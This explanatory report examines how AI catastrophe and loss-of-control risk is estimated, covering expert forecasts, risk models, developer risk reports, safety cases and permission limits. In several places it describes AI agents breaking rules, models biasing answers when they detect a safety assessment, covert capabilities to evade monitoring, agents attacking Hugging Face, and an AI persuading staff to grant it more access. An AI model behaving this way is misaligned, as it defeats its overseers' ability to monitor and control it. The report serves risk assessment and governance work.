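An experiment measures how an AI system behaves under conditions the researchers choose. In Tencent's first simulation, agents with an opportunity to break a rule did so 55 per cent of the time when the rule was missing from their summary. The simulation could not measure how often real summaries lose a rule. If experts put that share between 0.5 and 50 per cent, the chance that an agent with an opportunity to break a rule has lost it from its summary and then breaks it is between 0.3 and 28 per cent. Repeating the experiment to measure the 55 per cent more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

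Incident records come from real use, but they seldom include enough detail to identify the cause. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), but those totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role either, even when other sources confirm it. The past may also be a poor guide to more capable systems. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe present technology, not the future systems people worry about.

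Expert judgement can fill any gap, so it is easy to overuse. Experts need test results or real cases to calibrate their estimates, and few people know both AI and, say, the methods of ransomware gangs. Jackson and colleagues think the use of expert estimates is growing partly to make up for inadequate tests. An expert will usually supply a missing number when asked, but doing so does not improve the underlying evidence.

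### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
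| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

A median doesn't show how much individual forecasters differ, and older studies found large gaps between groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, as Hadshar reports, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent among experts and 2.13 per cent among superforecasters. In 2024 the institute published a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, about 170 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent.

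Different expectations about the pace of AI can explain only part of a gap that large. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's forecast for 2100 was only five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about whether people could contain a disaster once it had begun, as it was with Carlsmith's fifth premise. The groups are much closer on smaller disasters. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Some of the disagreement is also about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

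Forecasters' past results don't settle whether to trust experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions from 2022 with known answers. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

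Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The participants who worried more about AI overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and across all the questions experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The 2026 panel may be underestimating AI progress again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

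Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues mention promising work in which simulated estimates correlated strongly with human ones. However, a strong correlation does not show that the estimates agree, since it would be perfect even if every simulated estimate were exactly a tenth of the human one. Jackson and colleagues also cite research by Selby and colleagues, who found that language models favored well-documented settings and that different models gave inconsistent answers.

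Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular. A language model trained on reports that share a mistake will tend to repeat it, so its agreement with their authors is weak evidence. A more capable model might detect that it is being used in a safety assessment and bias its answers. This matters most for loss of control, because the analyst would be relying on the honesty of the kind of system whose honesty is in doubt. Researchers can test a simulated expert on questions they have already answered by experiment, but a model that does well on those could still mislead them on questions they haven't answered.

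### Why a list of scenarios gives a minimum

Analysts usually estimate a total risk by adding up the scenarios they have thought of. The true total has another part:

total risk = risk from listed scenarios + risk from unlisted scenarios

The last term can't be negative, so the listed scenarios give a lower bound. This assumes the analyst hasn't overestimated them or counted the same harm twice, as may have happened with the overlapping threats in the bowtie.

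A model could leave out a large share of the possible scenarios. SaferAI modelled nine of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack that its classifications allowed. Jackson and colleagues say that the field has no objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have catalogued attacks for years.

The total risk from the listed scenarios is only a lower bound, so it can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe. If a regulator accepts a risk of 1 per cent and the listed scenarios add up to 3 per cent, the system is over the limit whatever the unlisted ones add. If the listed scenarios add up to 0.2 per cent, the system could still be over the limit. To show that it isn't, the developer would need an upper bound on the risk from scenarios that nobody has described.

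An analyst can rank safeguards without knowing the total risk from scenarios the model doesn't list. Suppose that monitoring removes 1 percentage point of risk from the listed scenarios and access control removes 0.4. Monitoring is the better choice unless access control removes at least 0.6 points more than monitoring does from the unlisted scenarios. The analyst only needs to judge whether the difference is that large. The ranking can still be wrong, especially if one of the safeguards is general, such as a shutdown mechanism, and mainly protects against dangers that nobody foresaw.

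The lower bound also applies only to total harm, not to the increase in harm that AI causes. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. AI could also reduce it in a scenario the team left out, so adding that scenario might lower the estimated increase.

Analysts can make the list longer and the scenarios more detailed, but every addition needs more data. A model with *n* inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, which is 10 pairs for five inputs and 253 for the 23 inputs on the left side of the bowtie. Workshop participants doubted that the available evidence justified very detailed models. A simpler model with rough inputs may leave out more, but its users can at least see what it assumes.

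### The chance that the risk model is wrong

A complete list would still leave the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how this changes the meaning of a very small probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the condition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so:

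P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the report is wrong and that, if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Her own estimate should be:

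0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

Her estimate is eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the developer improved its safeguards until the stated risk was zero, her estimate would fall only to ten in a million.

The smaller a stated probability is, the less it matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Almost any plausible chance of an error in the argument behind that figure would be far larger.

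Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be unsound by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin misjudged the Earth's age because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

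AI failure models can go wrong at each of these levels. ASI-PATH depends on the theory that the danger comes from a self-improving seed AI. The doubt about its gates concerns the model. The bowtie's severity score of 1.85 out of 10 looks like a calculation or labelling error.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also examined a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Its estimate of the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Other researchers found a flaw in it after the collider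 had been running for five years, although their corrected estimate was even lower.

One objection is that a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when the stated risk is one in a million, almost any other value is higher. This answer doesn't apply to the larger estimates common in work on AI. Suppose someone thinks the bowtie's 12.8 per cent has an even chance of being wrong. If she would expect 2 per cent in that case, her overall estimate falls from 12.8 to 7.4 per cent. If she would expect 60 per cent, it rises to 36.4 per cent. The formula therefore gives a strong reason to distrust claims of near-perfect safety, but no general reason to adjust a large estimate up or down.

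A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments both support a risk estimate of one in a million and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is still one in a thousand when both are unsound, the reader's estimate falls from eleven in a million to 1.1 in a million. But this only works if the arguments are independent, and two AI risk models aren't independent if they take their inputs from the same few surveys.

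### Whether to use numbers at all

Nobody can measure the chance that a risk model is wrong, so some critics think governments should not use the estimates these models produce. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify such an estimate: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

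They accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by using the laws of physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. There is no similar basis for estimating the risk from AI, and the extinction of other animals and the Industrial Revolution provide very little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster's good record doesn't help either, because ordinary forecasts hardly test judgement of tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, their forecasts differ on only one event in 100, and then only slightly. With a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

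That calculation is persuasive for someone choosing between 1 per cent and one in a million, but less so for larger estimates. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to each of 50 independent events whose true chance is 2 per cent, she will expect ten of them and see about one, so her mistake will soon be obvious. There are no 50 events similar to an AI catastrophe to test her on, so the lack of past cases is the stronger objection.

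Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government must justify restricting what people can do, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not a justification. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, which researchers can score within a few years.

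Defenders of numerical estimates reply that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large trials to draw on, and argues that there is no alternative to rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. A government that weighs costs against expected losses and rejects the measure is implicitly treating the chance of disaster as below 1 in 10,000. To decide, it only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that, not the exact figure.

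Readers can also check explicit probabilities against one another. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. In her example, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the last two imply an existential risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

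These figures contradict one another. Futures with such an attack already contribute 0.01 × 0.001 to the risk, or ten in a million, which is ten times the person's stated total. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had only called both events unlikely.

Consistency is still a low standard. Estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent can each be consistent, yet at least one of them must be badly wrong. Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasters who had raised the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine to 70 per cent two weeks before it happened. Those forecasters responded well to evidence, but they learned within weeks whether the invasion would happen. Nobody will learn whether a forecast of extinction was right in time to use the answer.

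Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid judging probabilities either, since they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. But they are right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. The best reason to publish an estimate is to show the reasoning behind it, so an estimate without that reasoning has little value.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to show how much of an estimate is ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are similar would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so Lohn sets "belief" in a star at 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is ignorance.

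For AI, he would have experts divide 100 per cent between confidence in a catastrophe, confidence in no catastrophe, and ignorance. Answers of 25, 75 and 0 and of 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 both correspond to a probability of 25 per cent, because the first number is a quarter of the first two combined. But the first expert claims to understand the question fully and the second claims to know almost nothing, which is useful information that a single probability leaves out. A government told that belief is 0.1 per cent and plausibility is 99.7 per cent still has to decide how cautious to be.

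### Proposals from the 2026 workshop

Jackson, Lohn and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a single risk model that escapes these limits. They propose, among other things, keeping several models side by side. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but rank two safeguards by value in the same order, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards. Where the models' results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible.

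Combining the models into one estimate would be hard. Weather forecasters weight each model by how well it predicted past weather. There have been no AI catastrophes to test these models against, so the weights would depend on somebody's opinion of the models.

Another proposal is to validate parts of a risk model when nobody can validate the whole. Researchers already run trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with full access to an AI model. Suppose experts estimate that AI raises an attacker's chance of completing one stage of an attack from 20 to 40 per cent, but in a trial the chance rises to only 25 per cent. The analyst can correct that number and should also review the untested stages, since the same experts may have overestimated AI's effect there too.

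As a related check, Ord and colleagues recommended testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. They also suggested that a "red team" try to demonstrate the risk while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively, with each team criticizing the other's work.

The workshop's participants also wanted analysts to record every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. For the invented server agent, one entry might be that the engineer reads the command itself and not a summary. If the company changed its approval screen, the analyst could see from that entry that the chance of both safeguards failing had to be recalculated. The participants thought that events like this, or the release of a much more capable AI model, should prompt an update, and that updating only on a fixed schedule would not be enough.

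A record of assumptions would also show which inputs share a source, such as the three in the bowtie that depend on Carlsmith's 40 per cent. Anyone who doubted that figure could then find and change all three.

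## How failure models guide research priorities and safety decisions

A research funder may be able to use a failure model's diagram to find the step most worth improving, and the ranges of the model's inputs to identify which unknown to study before making a decision.

### Which step to improve

In the invented server example, a misleading summary causes both the monitor and the engineer to miss one dangerous command in 1,000. Each also misses about nine in 1,000 despite an adequate summary. Halving the rate of misleading summaries lowers the chance of a dangerous command getting through by 46 per cent. Halving the monitor's rate of judgement errors lowers it by only 4 per cent, because the engineer already catches nearly all of those mistakes. A developer who looked only at the monitor's record would work on its judgement anyway, because poor judgement causes nine in ten of the monitor's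 misses.

A simple chain gives less guidance. Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps in a cyber attack, so halving any one probability halves the expected harm. The chain doesn't show which probability is cheapest to halve, so the funder has to find that out separately. The 2026 bowtie also left out costs when it ranked barriers.

### The value of information

The value of information is the average improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For options *a* and an unknown quantity θ, it is:

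value = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

*U* is the net benefit of an option, and *E* is the average over the possible values of θ. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best option. In the second, she picks one option without knowing θ. If the same option is best for every value of θ, the two terms are equal and learning θ is worth nothing.

Suppose a company must buy one of two safeguards against an AI agent that could do $1 billion of damage. Each costs $20 million. Access control would stop 50 per cent of harmful attempts. A monitor is equally likely to stop 40 per cent or 80 per cent, an average of 60. The chance that the agent makes a harmful attempt at all is far more uncertain, and is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

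Without further research, the company should buy the monitor. Learning the chance of an attempt can't change that choice, because the monitor is the better purchase whether attempts are rare or common. Learning how well the monitor works could change it, since the company would switch to access control if it found that the monitor stops only 40 per cent of attempts. If the company knew this before choosing, it would stop 80 per cent of attempts half the time and 50 per cent the other half, an average of 65 per cent instead of 60. The expected damage without a safeguard is about $50 million, so the extra 5 percentage points are worth about $2.5 million.

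| What the company could learn first | Possible values | Value if it must buy one safeguard | Value if it can also buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 | $0 | $10 million |
| Share of attempts the monitor stops | 40% or 80% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The last column shows how much the answer depends on the decision. If attempts are rare, both safeguards cost far more than they save, so a company that can choose to buy neither would save nearly $20 million by learning this. There is a 50% chance that attempts are rare, so the information is worth about $10 million.

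These figures assume that the study's result is certain to be correct. Suppose instead that a trial of the monitor is right four times in five. After a good result, the company should expect the monitor to stop 72 per cent of attempts. After a bad one, it should expect 48 per cent, slightly worse than access control. If the company uses the result to choose between the two, it will stop 61 per cent of attempts on average, up from 60 per cent without the trial, so the trial is worth only $0.5 million.

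The same reasoning applies to the very wide range of estimates for the probability of loss of control. A foundation that has already committed its budget to AI safety may gain little by narrowing that range, and more by finding out which safeguards fail together. A government deciding whether to allow a kind of AI system has more use for the overall probability. The foundation and the government both still need judgement to list their options and put a value on the damage.

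### Influence on research agendas

Showing that a failure model influenced a research agenda requires a record of the options people considered and how the model changed their choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission came close to providing such a record when it drew on the reactor study's findings in its rules after Three Mile Island. These records are harder to find in AI research, where people often cite a model as a reason for work they might have done anyway.

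In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tried to bring hazard analysis into the choice of research projects. They divided risk into a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it, and linked areas of research to each factor. They also wrote a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", for researchers to attach to their papers. It covers how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk and whether it would also make AI more capable. But a researcher can fill in the sheet after finishing the project, and good answers then show only that the project is defensible. A sheet submitted with the funding application and kept with the sheets for rejected projects would be much better evidence that the analysis affected the choice.

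Chin (2025) argues in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that most warnings about AI catastrophe are vague and don't give a step-by-step path from present systems to disaster. The paper covers six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. For each, it identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and includes a flowchart of one example. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

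Chin chose three of the six risks, including sudden loss of control, because AI companies already tested for the abilities behind them, so the existing testing agenda shaped the failure model for those three. The flowcharts may still be useful, since they divide a broad worry into steps where somebody could intervene.

Chin also classifies each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and lists countermeasures for each classification. Chin gives chemical, biological and nuclear risks an "internalized" reach, which the paper defines as consequences mostly confined to those directly involved, but a pathogen released by a terrorist would mainly hurt people who were not directly involved. Impact assessments and several other measures appear only under "externalized" reach, so a reader who trusted the "internalized" label would skip them.

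Chin's review of earlier work cites Barrett and Baum's fault tree for the recommendation that superintelligence catastrophe be a significant research priority. This recommendation supports studying the subject as a whole. It is unlikely to have come from comparing the tree's branches, because Barrett and Baum did not assign them probabilities.

The research agenda with the widest backing is the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its section on loss of control calls for better ways to assess and forecast the abilities an AI system would need to undermine human control, such as evading oversight, persuading people and acquiring money or computing power. It also calls for research on how often and why AI systems use such abilities against their developers' wishes. Among promising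 projects, the *Singapore Consensus* suggests trying to quantify each leading control strategy's chance of success. Its example is an MIT research program on chains of oversight in which less capable AI systems supervise more capable ones.

These numbers would be useful to anyone building an event tree for loss of control, but the list did not come from such a tree. A planning committee drafted the document from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of several AI companies, and revised it after participants commented. Song and colleagues observe that bowties, event trees and similar methods are not yet widely used for AI. They therefore made failure modelling itself a research priority and set their other priorities by consensus.

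The influence of incidents is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack showed why the company should not rely only on isolating its most capable models, and that it now monitors them in most settings.

### What the laws require

Governments have begun to require some of this analysis. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.3 of the code commits them to model every systemic risk they have identified, using at least state-of-the-art methods and building on their earlier scenarios. Loss of control is one of the risks they have to consider. As Chin notes, the code defines risk modelling as a structured way to specify the pathways by which a risk might materialize, so a diagram without numbers could qualify. A separate measure calls for an estimate of probability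 and severity, which can be a word such as "moderate" or a percentage.

The code does not specify which methods count as state of the art or how many pathways a company must examine. Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they have to justify them. One company could model loss of control with three short scenarios and another with a large fault tree, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for comparing them.

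California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of such risks from using models internally. Stix and colleagues point out that the law also includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report.

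California's SB 53 does not prescribe a method of risk modelling or set a probability above which a risk is "material". If one developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another estimates it at 1 in a million, the definition does not settle whether either risk is material. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 and leaves the same questions open. The main difference is its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

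Companies have considerable freedom in applying these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups the catastrophic risks in California's rules and the systemic risks in Europe's under one heading. Its assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis examined internal use, so whether OpenAI's assessments cover that setting depends on which cases it includes.

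According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stricter rules that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable. The assessment would then be part of deciding whether a company could proceed, but someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

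### Risk reports and their verdicts

Anthropic has developed the most detailed public form of risk assessment for its own models. It began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They published this conclusion with an internal review and one from METR.

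Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned AI into eight claims. It uses "covert capabilities" to mean abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the company's oversight. It calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across many situations and context-dependent if it appears only in some.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
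| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5. The company would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. The company would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
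| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

Each of these claims rests on narrower claims and evidence. For claim 3, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Overall, Anthropic judges the risk to be "low".

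It makes sense to put claim 1 first because several of the other claims depend on it. The lack of observed severe misalignment in earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden it. A model with strong covert capabilities could also evade the monitoring that supports claim 5. A mistake about claim 1 would therefore weaken several claims at once, much as the misleading summary defeated both safeguards on the server. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and puts the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations.

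Claim 7 has to cover every scenario Anthropic didn't think of. The company examined eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. As with any list of scenarios, strong arguments about the listed ones are no evidence about any that were left out.

Because the claims are in words, readers can't combine them reliably, and two readers who accept the whole report could still disagree about whether to release the model. If one reader takes "very unlikely" in claim 3 to mean 1 to 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 to mean 50 to 70 per cent, she would put the chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists and the company fails to mitigate it at 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. Another reader, who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000, would put it at 0.05 per cent or less.

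Verbal ratings can also hide a trend. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its February *Risk Report*. In a later report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", an increase that the rating alone would have hidden. By August the rating for misalignment was "low". The February report called the threat "sabotage" and organized its argument differently, so the February and August ratings may not measure exactly the same thing.

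A safety assessment can turn out to have relied on a safeguard that wasn't working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. An assessor working from a diagram of the safeguards would have marked the classifier as present throughout.

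Outside review is still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz says they criticized the method but agreed that the risk is low. The risk report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is circular in the same way as using simulated experts.

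It is also unclear what would happen if the rating were worse. Nathan Calvin, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, objects that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility may well be useful when the evidence is this uncertain, but it means outsiders can't predict a decision from the rating.

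### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to support that conclusion, whereas a risk report can reach any verdict, including that the risk is high. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

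For the server agent, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to maintain one company's servers for the next three months. One supporting claim would be that the agent cannot reach the backup, with a network map as evidence. Another would be that very few dangerous commands get past both safeguards, with trials as evidence. If the trials had tested each safeguard separately, a reviewer with the fault tree could object that nobody had ruled out the misleading summary. The safety case must address each minimal cut set in the tree.

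Doubts about the supporting claims add up. The developer may also be biased because it starts with the conclusion it wants and looks for evidence to support it. A reviewer can help counter this bias by trying to build the opposite case.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI describes as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk based on evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because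 new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable.

OpenAI's definition doesn't call for a probability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigation, and most are practices to follow, such as keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. A developer can use these practices in a safety case, but still has to connect each one to a claim about the remaining risk and explain why that much risk is acceptable.

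The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A firmer rule would specify which decisions the group must review.

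### Limits that don't need a probability

A developer can also reduce the damage an AI system could do without first estimating how likely it is to misbehave. Stix and colleagues take this approach because they think researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They would instead limit three things outside the model:

- its deployment context, meaning the task and the environment in which it works
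- its affordances, meaning the tools and other opportunities it has to affect the world
- its permissions, meaning what it is authorized to do with them

An organization would first decide whether the context is high-stakes, such as military systems, critical infrastructure or AI research, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. It would then keep only the affordances the task needs and consider everything each one would make possible, including unintended actions. Permissions would follow the principle of least privilege, an established computer security rule that gives each user only the access the job requires. The server agent might need a connection to the database but only permission to read it. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI system might persuade poorly informed staff to give it more access.

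These limits are useful whether a failure comes from misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues argue that both are likely to remain possible, and that competition will push people to give AI systems wider access. They consider it highly likely that society will at some point face a threat of losing control, though they deliberately give no figure. The case for removing an unnecessary permission doesn't depend on that judgement.

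When a limit is expensive, it is hard to decide whether to impose it without estimating the probability of the failure it prevents. Suppose the company forbids the server agent to delete anything, and staff spend 400 hours a year doing the deletions themselves, at $100 an hour. The ban then costs $40,000 a year. Without the ban, but with the shared summary, the company would lose its database about once in 460 years. If a loss costs $10 million, the expected loss is about $22,000 a year, so the ban costs nearly twice as much as it could save. If a loss costs $100 million, the expected loss is about $220,000 a year, and the ban is well worth its cost. The company can skip this calculation only if the limit is cheap or if it refuses to risk the loss at any price.

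Stix and colleagues accept that organizations must weigh the benefits of giving an AI system more freedom against the risks of less human oversight. This trade-off is hardest in AI research, which they count as a high-stakes context. A company loses almost nothing by keeping an email assistant away from its training systems, but an agent meant to improve those systems needs access to them.
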